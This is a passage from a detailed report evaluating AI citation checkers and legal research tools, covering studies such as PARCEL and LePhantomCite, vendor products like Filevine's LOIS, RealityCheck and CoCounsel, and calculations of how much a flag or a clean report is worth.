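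In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), Demir and Canbaz, who built PARCEL, tested four models from 2025 on Hellyer's data. They removed the relationships on which reasonable experts might disagree, which left 329. CourtListener had the full text of the later opinion for 239 of them. The models sorted each relationship into one of five groups: invalidated, criticized or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, or neutral. In a harder version, they chose the exact label, such as "disapproved as stated in".

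Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the five groups, with 79.1% correct, but a program that always chose "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. GPT-5-mini did best on the exact labels, with 67.7%.

The 30 invalidated relationships matter most to a lawyer. Gemini recognized 21 of them, a recall of 70%. It labeled 25 relationships as invalidated in all, four of them wrongly. With only 30 examples, the true recall could easily be 10 or 15 percentage points higher or lower.

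Demir and Canbaz also measured how serious each mistake was by placing the groups on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and counting how far each answer was from the right one. Gemini was off by 0.39 points on average. This measure distinguishes small errors from large ones, but not by their direction. Calling an invalidated case neutral and calling a neutral case invalidated both count as four-point errors, although the first is much worse for a lawyer.

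Some of the model's errors are debatable. One court said that the rule from *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. The model's label was "criticized" and the answer key's was "not followed", but both are reasonable. In another example, a court corrected a claimant's reading of *Kail v. Heckler*. The model wrongly treated this as narrowing *Kail* itself, which would put an undeserved warning on the case.

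Gemini's 21% error rate is not directly comparable with the 33% for Shepard's and 38% for KeyCite, because the services had a harder task. They had to find the negative treatments among all the citations in each opinion, whereas the models received pairs that a service had already flagged. Only ten of the 239 relationships were neutral, too few to learn much about false alarms on ordinary citations. Gemini recognized five of the ten.

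Demir and Canbaz also give conflicting accounts of how much text they supplied to the models. In one place they say they supplied only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, and in another the whole opinion. The difference matters because they found decisive information that appeared only in footnotes. The Free Law Project's window of six sentences on either side could miss such a footnote.

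### Checking one passage

Filevine's citator, part of its LOIS system, starts from a passage instead of a case. The lawyer highlights the sentences the argument depends on. The program follows citation links to later opinions and, separately, searches its whole collection for opinions with similar reasoning. Language models then read the most likely candidates and describe any conflicts. The resulting report rates how severe each conflict is and explains how each opinion treats the highlighted rule.

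For *Chevron*, a lawyer could highlight the sentences on the Clean Air Act and ask about only those. The similarity search can also find conflicts between decisions that don't cite each other. Rizner gives the example of two contradictory decisions, one from 1985 and one from 2005, that a citator relying on citation links would treat as unrelated.

A contradiction does not by itself make the older case bad law. An Ohio court cannot overrule a Texas court on Texas law, and a trial judge who disagrees with an appeals court cannot change its rule. A program therefore has to account for which courts bind which others. The Free Law Project had also left this feature for a later stage.

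Rizner confirmed to Legal Tech Monitor that a lawyer who checks only one passage of a long opinion might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another issue. Filevine's Ryan Anderson suggested that highlighting the full opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but the company had not tested this. Missing the reversal is serious if the higher court vacated the entire decision, because the highlighted passage then has no binding force even if no later court criticized it.

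A tool should check the case's direct history before it checks the passage. Direct history takes less interpretation because an appeal is a later stage of the same case, and the higher court states what it did with the lower court's decision.

Anderson says the citator performs as well as or better than the leading ones from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The evaluation Filevine shared with Legal Tech Monitor tested the company's brief checker, so it does not settle that claim.

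### Authority and arguments that the brief leaves out

Checking a brief's citations cannot reveal a contrary decision that the brief omits, because nothing in the draft points to it, as Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence*. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court.

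Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the research. Software can do some of this, since a lawyer could run a similarity search like Filevine's for each main proposition and might find a contrary case that the brief never mentions. But an empty result may only mean that the search was poor. Having a model review the finished draft probably won't be enough either, because models that review AI-written clinical notes also tend to miss omissions. None of the five kinds of remedy tested in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) fixed the problem.

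Researchers can test for omissions if experts first list what a complete answer must contain, though a lawyer checking a real brief has no such list. The company Vals AI uses these lists in its Legal Research Bench, which *Thomson* (2026) uses to evaluate models. An agent gets up to three hours to research a question with tools that include a search of CourtListener. Some questions require it to reconcile conflicting authorities or work out whether a rule is still in force. The answer scores zero unless it meets every item on the experts' list, because a partly correct answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point.

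The tests of AI-written briefs mentioned earlier, in which models relied on decisions that courts had set aside, come from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments. According to Hicks, Harvey built its test from opinions in CourtListener and federal cases in RECAP, the Free Law Project's archive of court records. In part of the test, the models could search for case law through the project's connector. Access to real opinions makes a model less likely to invent cases, but it can still miss what later happened to a decision.

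Harvey has a large commercial interest in this subject. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports that the company has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 3,000 customers. Harvey also sells access to more than nine million CourtListener opinions for legal research and drafting. The Free Law Project also benefits when a test shows the value of its records. Hicks's account shows that the strongest models sometimes make these mistakes, but she gives no error rates.

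The needless concessions and dropped arguments in Harvey's test are even further from what a citation checker examines. Suppose a company argued at trial that a claim against it was filed too late and that the company had not been careless. An AI-written appeal brief might concede that the claim was filed on time and argue only that the company was not careless. Every case the brief cites could be real, relevant and still good law, yet the company may have lost its best defense, since appeals courts generally do not consider arguments that a party leaves out of its opening brief.

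A program with access to the earlier filings could list their arguments and report any that are missing from the new brief. It would have more trouble telling whether an omission was a mistake, because lawyers sometimes drop a weak argument to make the rest of the brief more credible, and the text looks the same in both cases.

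## How well complete checking systems perform

Lawyers who check a brief with software usually want to run every check at once. They upload the document, and the program finds the citations, tests each one and reports the results. In the most detailed public test of such systems, the agent that caught the most errors found 84% of them, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Companies publish much less about their products, and no independent group appears to have measured the accuracy of a commercial checker.

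### Research tools and checkers

A legal research tool takes a question and writes an answer with links to cases and statutes. A citation checker takes an existing document and gives a verdict on each citation. Most research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches a database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which answers from them instead of only from what it learned in training.

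The error rate of a company's research tool is a poor guide to how well its checker performs, because a research tool that fails adds a new error to the lawyer's work, while a checker that fails misses an existing error or flags a correct citation. But both products have to match claims with sources, and outsiders have tested the research tools much more.

The best-known test, reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4, which had to answer from memory. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick the ones that the tools got wrong.

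The researchers asked whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported it. They called an answer "misgrounded" if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it said that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

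By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*.

One Lexis+ AI answer would also have been hard for a checker to catch. It relied on the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, but it linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that described *Casey* and that no court had overturned. A program that checked only whether the linked case existed and was still good law would have approved the answer.

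*Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, a post on 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, objected that the study's prompts often contained false statements. Only 22 of the 202 questions were built on a false premise, so even if Westlaw's tool had failed all of them, they would account for just 11 points of its 33% hallucination rate. Another 70 questions covered disagreements between courts, overturned cases and recent changes in the law, and were probably harder than a typical day's research. The study is good evidence that these tools could cite real sources for false claims, but weaker evidence of how often lawyers ran into the problem.

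### What later tests of research tools found

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing the laws of all fifty states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people draw benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from tables that government lawyers take six months to compile.

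Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Westlaw's tool mostly erred by answering "yes" wrongly, while Lexis+ AI mostly erred by missing laws. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, though 69% of its "yes" answers were right. Westlaw's search box accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave the other systems.

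STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers helped develop, scored 83%. The researchers reviewed its 181 apparent false positives and found that 135 were correct answers that the government lawyers had missed, which raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not recheck all the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so the 92% is not comparable with the other two scores. In a smaller review of three questions, however, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct.

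Legal AI did better in other tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested three legal research tools and ChatGPT with web search in July 2025. LLRX reports that the legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and a group of lawyers 69%. In a randomized trial that LLRX also describes, law students who used Vincent AI, a research tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI.

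The error rate evidently depends on the questions as well as the tool. None of these tests involved auditing a brief, and the Vals test also left out drafting pleadings and formatting citations, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Answers from research tools still reach court unchecked. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

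### How LePhantomCite tests a checker

LePhantomCite, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether a system can find the bad citations in legal writing. It has 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

A thousand of the excerpts come from 245 federal appellate briefs filed from 2012 to 2021. The researchers planted errors in half of these. When they invented a citation or changed a case name, they made the same change throughout the brief, so a model could not find the error by comparing two mentions of the case. The other 300 excerpts each contain a language model's attempt to state a case's main holding, followed by the citation.

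Each tested system has to copy out the parts of the excerpt it identifies as wrong. A flag counts as correct if its text contains the known error or is contained in it, so a flag can be slightly too long or too short. But if a system rewords the brief when it reports an error, the benchmark may count the flag as a false alarm and the error as a miss.

The researchers ran five models as agents in a system of their own design. The agent keeps a written record of its beliefs about the excerpt and works as follows:

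1. It lists the citations, quotations and holdings it has found.
2. It marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending.
3. It chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, opening an opinion, searching inside it or searching the web.
4. It updates the record with the result and chooses again.

The run ends when the agent answers or after 30 steps. The record matters because one excerpt can require many searches, and an earlier design without it tended to lose track of earlier decisions.

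For comparison, the researchers also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8. It used Anthropic's own agent software for up to 30 turns and could make several searches per turn.

### Which system did best

Liu and colleagues set aside 390 of the excerpts for the final test. The last column of the table, calculated from recall and precision, shows approximately how many false alarms a user would have to clear for every 100 errors in the text.

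| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 score | False alarms per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 329 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% | 160 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 206 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 301 |

Claude Code has the best F1 score, but the best choice depends on how many false alarms a user will accept. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would catch about 22 more than Claude Code and raise about 103 more false alarms, nearly five for each additional error caught. A lawyer about to sign a brief might accept the extra false alarms, but a court clerk who screens hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code.

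Access to sources made a large difference. Without search tools, GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors, 26 percentage points less than it did as an agent. Checks by several models also failed in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. According to the law firm Steptoe, the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors. The fabrications remained, and the court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented. Steptoe recommends having a model retrieve the full text of every source and check each quotation and claim against it, then having a second model do the same.

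Search tools helped some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more errors with them, but its precision fell from 25.3% to 16.9%. It often treated a case missing from CourtListener as invented.

However, the coverage gap does not explain most of the false alarms. GPT-5's scores imply about 385 false flags in the test, but it flagged only 33 of the 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacked. Even several flags for each of those 33 would account for less than half of the total. Liu and colleagues do not break down the rest. Some may result from the matching rule, and others may be quotations or holdings that the agent failed to confirm.

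### Which errors the agents missed

Recall varied greatly with the type of error.

| Error | Number in the benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pinpoint | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% | Under 10% |
| Misquotation | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 71.7% |
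| Misrepresented content | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 66.4% |

The paper gives an implausible margin of error for Claude Code on pinpoints, but the agent's overall recall implies that it caught fewer than one in ten wrong page numbers. Before the paper, Liu and colleagues published a blog post with different results for GPT-5, including a recall of 18.2% on pinpoints.

Every agent except Qwen3.6-27B, including GPT-5, had its lowest recall on pinpoint errors. Qwen3.6-27B did slightly worse on misrepresented content. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest type for all systems to detect. Its claim that misrepresentation is the error most likely to distort the outcome of a case is more convincing, since a wrong page rarely misleads a judge about the law.

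The percentages are consistent with a test set of 314 errors, of which GPT-5 missed 49: 25 wrong pages, 22 misrepresented holdings and two misquotations.

Eighteen of the misses (about 37%) happened because the agent reached its 30-step limit before it had checked the citation. It reached the limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the median excerpt has only two different citations. This was partly because it repeated the same search, or a very similar one, in more than half of its runs. When a search found nothing, the agent often tried it again instead of drawing a conclusion.

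Another 15 (31%) were reliability failures. The agent answered before it had checked every citation on its list, overlooked some of the text that belonged to a citation, or returned its answer in a format the scoring program could not use.

These 33 misses look easier to fix than errors of judgment. A higher limit would give the agent time to finish, and an ordinary program could keep the list of citations and continue until each one had a result. If GPT-5 then caught all 33 errors, its recall would rise to about 95%. That is an upper bound, because some of the errors may be incorrect page references to opinions whose free copies have no page numbers.

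Longer documents would make the step problem worse. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps for an excerpt with three or four citations, counting repeats. At that rate, a brief with 50 citations would take more than 200 steps. Splitting the brief into short passages would keep each run short, but the agent could then lose information it needs, such as the full citation behind a short form.

### How far the results apply to real briefs

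LePhantomCite has many more errors than an ordinary brief from a careful lawyer, and the researchers planted most of them one at a time. Real AI-written passages can combine a false quotation with a wrong page and an overstated holding, which gives a checker several chances to notice a problem. Other real errors are probably subtler than a random change to a sentence. Liu and colleagues expect real filings to be harder to check overall.

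The misrepresentation score should be interpreted with particular care. About 258 of the 416 examples are the language models' failed attempts to state a case's main holding. These real AI errors have an advantage over planted ones, but each is a short statement with one citation, which is easier to interpret than a paragraph from a brief.

The benchmark also does not test whether a case is still good law or whether the brief omits contrary authority.

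The results probably understate what the best current models can do. The test used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### RealityCheck's two layers

BriefCatch, which makes editing software for lawyers, sells a citation checker called RealityCheck. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs*, its first layer uses fixed rules, without AI, to compare the reporter volume, court and case name with legal databases. The second layer uses AI to check whether the quoted words are in the opinion and whether the opinion supports the proposition. RealityCheck labels each citation green for verified, yellow for caution or red for incorrect, with an explanation.

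The two-layer design is sensible because a database lookup gives the same answer every time and leaves the model only the questions that require reading. Moving the quotation check into the first layer might be even better, since a word search cannot invent a passage. Results from the second layer are likely to be less certain, so users should read the explanation to see whether a green label is based on a lookup, a matching quotation or a model's opinion that the source supports the claim.

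The published examples do not show how accurate RealityCheck is. Above the Law tried it on a brief that the law firm Gordon Rees had already admitted contained hallucinations, and was pleased with the result. BriefCatch's own case study used a filing from *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, in which the Fifth Circuit had found invented quotations, misstated holdings and citations that led to other cases. Both examples show that the tool can flag serious errors in a bad brief, but neither includes a count of the errors it missed or the correct citations it flagged. Even with those counts, two briefs would be too few to measure its accuracy.

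### What Filevine's evaluation measured

Filevine's evaluation of LOIS is larger. Legal Tech Monitor, which saw the company's unpublished paper, reports that Filevine started with 1,314 matters in which a judge had identified possible AI hallucinations. The company kept only filings by lawyers in federal courts, which left 103 cases, and 68 of those had complete enough records to use.

For each one, the company ran the offending brief through LOIS with the same prompt and compared the report with the judge's order. It blocked general web searches so the system could not find news articles about the case. This was a good precaution because many of these briefs became notorious.

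The 68 briefs contained 2,073 citations. LOIS verified 61.8% of them and flagged 38.2%, or about 792, for a lawyer to review. It found severe errors in 8.4% of all the citations, meaning the brief misstated the holding or the citation led to the wrong case or to no case. Every brief received at least one flag.

That last result is almost meaningless, because the briefs average about 30 citations each, and a program that flagged 38.2% of citations at random would almost certainly flag at least one in a brief of that length. The chance that it would flag none is 0.618 to the power of 30, which is less than one in a million.

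The evaluation does not establish LOIS's precision, because Filevine did not publish how many of the 792 flags were right. Some flags meant only that LOIS could not access the authority. Others are debatable, such as the verdict on *Watson v. State of California* discussed earlier. The evaluation also does not give a false positive rate, because every brief came from a case in which a judge had already found problems, and no one scored the correct citations separately.

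Recall is uncertain too. Legal Tech Monitor reports that LOIS caught the same defects that courts had flagged. But a judge who has found several fake cases has little reason to check every remaining citation, so some of the 1,281 citations that LOIS verified could have defects that both the judge and the software missed.

Filevine could answer some of these questions with the material it already has. It could publish the number of defects in the judges' orders and the share that LOIS caught. It could also run LOIS on the opposing party's briefs from the same 68 matters. Those briefs concern the same disputes and courts, and most of them probably contain far fewer defects. If lawyers then reviewed the flags, Filevine could reasonably estimate how often LOIS raises false alarms in ordinary work.

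### What "fiduciary-grade" means

In 2026 Thomson Reuters opened early access to a rebuilt version of CoCounsel, its AI assistant for lawyers, and called it "fiduciary-grade". A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer is for a client. According to Steptoe, the company means that every output starts from authoritative content, every citation links to a source the lawyer can open, and the lawyer can inspect the reasoning.

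These features are useful, but they don't measure accuracy. An answer that cited *Miranda* for the right to same-sex marriage could have all of them. Steptoe points out that a link shows that a source exists, but not that the source supports the sentence, is still good law or fits the record.

Thomson Reuters itself presents verification as the lawyer's job. Colbert (2026), who leads the company's CoCounsel litigation business, argues in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* that lawyers have only a draft unless they can trace an output to its source, check that the source is good law and inspect the reasoning. By this standard, a good product makes errors easier to find, which is a more modest promise than making few errors.

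In 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's research tool "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues found that the LexisNexis claim could be true only if a hallucination meant a link to a nonexistent document. The Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to count only invented authorities, although a colleague had defined hallucinations as plausible but completely false answers. Buyers should therefore ask which errors a company counts before comparing its rate with another company's.

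In July 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) compared its AI system Thomson with leading models with web access, using 53 research questions written by the company's own experts. Language models judged whether the answers were complete and whether the cited sources supported the claims. Checking the sources is better than checking only that the links work, but the sample is small. If a system got 80% of the questions right, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

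The company also has an internal benchmark called CoCoBench. Alexander (2026) argues in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* that bar exam questions and other standard tests do not resemble legal practice. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes one CoCoBench task that a former antitrust partner based on a problem from practice. It says experienced lawyers review results alongside an automated score. The criticism of standard tests is fair, and tasks like this one are probably more realistic, but the company still controls the questions, the scoring and which results are published.

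### Why there are no independent results

There appears to be no published independent test of a commercial citation checker's recall and false positive rate. Hellyer's 2018 study covered citators, and Ambrogi's trial of CiteCheck AI involved only a couple of briefs. Black surveys seven products, free and paid, but gives no accuracy figure for any of them.

Williams found the same gap for legal AI in general. New York's rules and guidelines tell lawyers to understand what their tools can and cannot do, but the state's bar association acknowledges that no independent studies or benchmarks are available. Williams still says that adequate tools exist for citation checking and gives a Westlaw product as an example. Such tools may be adequate for finding missing cases, but Williams gives no error rates to support the claim.

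Part of the problem is that legal AI companies restrict the use of their products much more tightly than AI companies in other fields do, as Magesh and colleagues note. Vendors can also stay out of comparisons. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the parts of the first Vals study that became public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appeared in Vals's later test of research tools, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported.

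The task is quite suitable for measurement. Williams contrasts generative AI with the software that lawyers use to find relevant documents in large collections, which courts have accepted for over a decade. That software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and its recall and precision are easy to calculate. Williams argues that AI-written documents lack these advantages because each one is unique and may take as much work to review as to write.

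A citation checker is much more like the document-sorting software. A brief has a fixed list of citations, and a lawyer can establish the right answer for most of them by reading the source, so the checker's accuracy can be measured. Williams's other objection still applies to how accurate the checker has to be, since one fabricated case in a brief can lead to sanctions even if a 5% miss rate would be acceptable in document review.

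### What a fair test would need

The studies above suggest most of the requirements:

- The test should include ordinary briefs as well as ones with known errors, and the vendor should not know which are which. Some errors should be real ones from AI-written filings, because planted errors may be easier to detect.
- At least two lawyers with access to Westlaw or Lexis should check every citation, including those that no judge mentioned. They should then review the answer key after the test, since the government lawyers' key for unemployment law was itself missing 135 correct answers.
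- The results should give recall for each type of error, along with the false positive rate. "Could not check" should be a separate result, or a tool could look careful by flagging everything outside its database.
- The lawyers should judge support in context. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation can still fail because of the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the case or the status of the source.
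- The files should resemble what lawyers actually upload, including scanned pages, long briefs, statutes and unpublished state decisions.
- Testers should run each document more than once and record the date and version of the product. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of its 24 answers changed.
- The test should include people doing the same checks, so that buyers can see whether the software improves on current practice.

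Testers also need a large enough sample, with about 140 errors of each type to estimate a recall of 90% to within five percentage points, and about 750 correct citations to estimate a false positive rate of 2% to within one point. These figures assume that citations are independent, but one badly scanned brief can cause dozens of mistakes, so the real numbers would be higher. LePhantomCite's final test had only about 53 wrong pages, so GPT-5's recall on them has a margin of error of 16 points.

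Vendors can train their products on a public benchmark, so part of the test should use new briefs that the organizers keep private until the test is over. The organizers would also have to repeat the test as the products and the law change. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor and coauthor of both *Hallucination-Free?* and *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, told Lerner that government testing of facial recognition had kept vendors more honest, but that a legal equivalent would take a lot of resources. Law librarians from three universities proposed doing some of this work.

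Courts could help by requiring that a checker be tested before they buy it. BriefCatch already offers RealityCheck to its federal and state court clients. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies audit products with LePhantomCite before choosing one.

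## What a flag or a clean report is worth

A lawyer reading a checker's report needs to know how likely a flagged citation is to be wrong, and how likely a cleared one is to be wrong. Recall and the false positive rate aren't enough to work out either probability, because both also depend on what share of the citations were wrong before the check. Even if a checker scores respectably on both measures, most of its flags on a good brief can be false alarms, and it can still miss an error in one brief out of three.

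### From error rates to probabilities

Let *p* be the share of citations that are wrong, *r* the checker's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Out of all the citations, the checker rightly flags a share *rp* and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *p*), so:

> chance that a flag is right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

It also clears a share (1 − *r*)*p* that are wrong and a share (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) that are correct:

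> chance that a cleared citation is wrong = (1 − r)p / ((1 − r)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Suppose a brief has 40 pinpoint citations and two of them (an assumed 5%) give the wrong page. At the rates from Verma's test on briefs, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would raise, on average, 0.82 × 2 = 1.6 correct flags and 0.144 × 38 = 5.5 false ones.

| | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 82.0% | 54.0% |
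| False positive rate | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Expected flags | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Expected flags that are right | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 23% | 34% |
| Chance that a cleared citation is wrong | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Chance of catching both errors | 67% | 29% |

The last row squares the recall, which assumes that missing one error makes missing the other no more likely.

A flag from Opus is better evidence of an error than one from GPT-5.4, because a flag multiplies the odds of an error by *r*/*f*, which is 10 for Opus and 5.7 for GPT-5.4. But a clearance from GPT-5.4 is better evidence that a citation is right, because it divides the odds of an error by nearly 5, compared with about 2 for Opus.

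Each citation that GPT-5.4 clears has a 1.1% chance of error, and it clears about 33 in this brief. A lawyer who read only the flagged citations would therefore file at least one wrong page in 33% of such briefs. With Opus, the figure would be 71%.

Even a flawless long brief would rarely get a clean report, meaning one with no flags. If false alarms are independent, GPT-5.4 would give a flawless 40-citation brief a clean report about 0.2% of the time, and Opus about 11%. A product that routinely returns clean reports on long briefs must therefore raise far fewer false alarms than these models did. It may be more accurate, or it may just flag very little, and a lawyer can't tell which from the clean reports.

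Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. With Verma's stricter instructions, Opus's chance of catching both errors rises from 29% to 60%, and it raises about one more flag per brief. GPT-5.4's chance rises from 67% to 79%, with nearly three more flags per brief.

The test had so few wrong pages that GPT-5.4's true recall could be anywhere from 74% to 90%, and its chance of catching both errors from 55% to 81%. A commercial tool also has to find the cited page first.

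Williams's point that each AI-written document is unique is also an objection to calculations like this one, and a 67% chance does not certify any particular brief. But a lawyer who files many similar briefs can use the rate to decide how much to read after the check, provided the test resembled those briefs.

### How error frequency and length change the result

The same flag means different things on an unedited AI draft and on a brief that a careful lawyer has already corrected.

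| Share of citations that are wrong | GPT-5.4: flag is right | GPT-5.4: cleared citation is wrong | Opus 4.6: flag is right | Opus 4.6: cleared citation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 23% | 1.1% | 34% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 39% | 2.3% | 53% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 65% | 6.6% | 77% | 13.9% |

If 1% of citations are wrong, a lawyer would check about 18 of GPT-5.4's flags to find one error. If 25% are wrong, two in three flags are correct, but one in 15 of the citations it clears is wrong.

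The precision figures from LePhantomCite need adjusting before being applied to ordinary briefs. About a quarter of its citations contain an error, and Liu and colleagues say they chose this mix to balance the test, not to match real documents. If 5% of the citations were wrong, Claude Code's precision would fall from 76% to about 34%, and GPT-5's from 41% to about 10%. The conversion is rough because the benchmark counts flagged pieces of text, and one citation can have several.

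There is no good figure for how often real briefs cite the wrong page. The closest numbers are from the Princeton drafting experiment, which found rates of 1.23% to 6.57% for the newer ChatGPT models. Those rates cover only invented and mismatched citations, and a lookup finds most of these.

A document's length does not change the chance that a given flag is right, but the chance of catching every error falls quickly as the document gets longer. If a tool catches each error with probability *r* and misses are independent, it catches all *k* errors with probability *r* to the power of *k*. In the table, 5% of citations are wrong at every document length.

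| Pinpoint citations (errors) | GPT-5.4: flags | GPT-5.4: catches all errors | Opus 4.6: flags | Opus 4.6: catches all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1) | 3.6 | 82% | 1.6 | 54% |
| 40 (2) | 7.1 | 67% | 3.1 | 29% |
| 100 (5) | 17.8 | 37% | 7.8 | 5% |
| 200 (10) | 35.6 | 14% | 15.7 | 0.2% |

Most of the appellate briefs Liu and colleagues collected had up to 200 citations, though not all of those citations would include a pinpoint page. Neither model is likely to find every wrong page in the longest briefs.

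### When misses come together

Misses within one brief are probably not independent. Two wrong pages may belong to the same badly scanned opinion, or a brief may paraphrase so loosely that the model accepts almost anything. If GPT-5.4 always caught both errors or neither, it would catch both 82% of the time instead of 67%, and miss both 18% of the time instead of 3%. The average number of missed errors would stay at 0.36, but they would be concentrated in fewer briefs.

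Whether two models miss the same errors matters more when a lawyer runs a second checker. If Opus and GPT-5.4 missed errors independently, both would miss a given error 8% of the time (0.18 × 0.46). A lawyer who read every citation that either model flagged would find both errors in 84% of briefs. If Opus caught only errors that GPT-5.4 also caught, the figure would stay at 67%.

PARCEL, the test in which models compared short claims with full opinions, gives some idea of how often models get the same claims wrong. Demir and Canbaz report that at least three of the seven models mislabeled 290 of the 3,396 claims (8.54%), and that all seven mislabeled eight (0.24%). If the models made mistakes independently, each at its own error rate, three or more would be wrong on only about 51 claims (1.5%), and all seven would almost never be wrong on the same claim.

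The counts also allow a rough estimate of how much a second model would help. The models made about 2,040 mistakes, and more than half fell on those 290 claims, so when one model mislabeled a claim, another model picked at random also mislabeled it 30% to 37% of the time. A second model would therefore correctly label about two-thirds of the claims that the first got wrong, which is useful but well short of the roughly 92% expected if mistakes were independent. These counts include every kind of wrong label, including false alarms, so the overlap for missed errors alone could be higher or lower.

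Demir and Canbaz are optimistic about combining models, for example by majority vote, because all seven were wrong on so few claims. But their data give little reason to choose voting. The right answer had a majority on 95.3% of claims, with four or more models wrong on the other 158, while Gemini 3 Flash alone got 97% right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found a larger gap. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 90% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

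Flagging a citation whenever any model objects makes better use of the models' variety, but the false alarms add up. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. If the errors of GPT-5.4 and Opus were equally correlated on the 40-citation brief, which is plausible, the pair would catch both wrong pages about 77% of the time and raise about 8.4 flags. GPT-5.4 alone does about as well with the stricter prompt, though it raises one or two more flags.

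A second model from a different company is probably a better choice than one from the same company as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or base architecture. Errors also overlapped more between models that were individually more accurate, so adding a second excellent checker may help less than its scores suggest. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated grader and found that the two tended to be wrong in the same places.

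When a citation includes a quotation, a word-by-word search is a more promising second check, because its failures have little to do with whether a page seems relevant.

### The argument that checking cancels the saving

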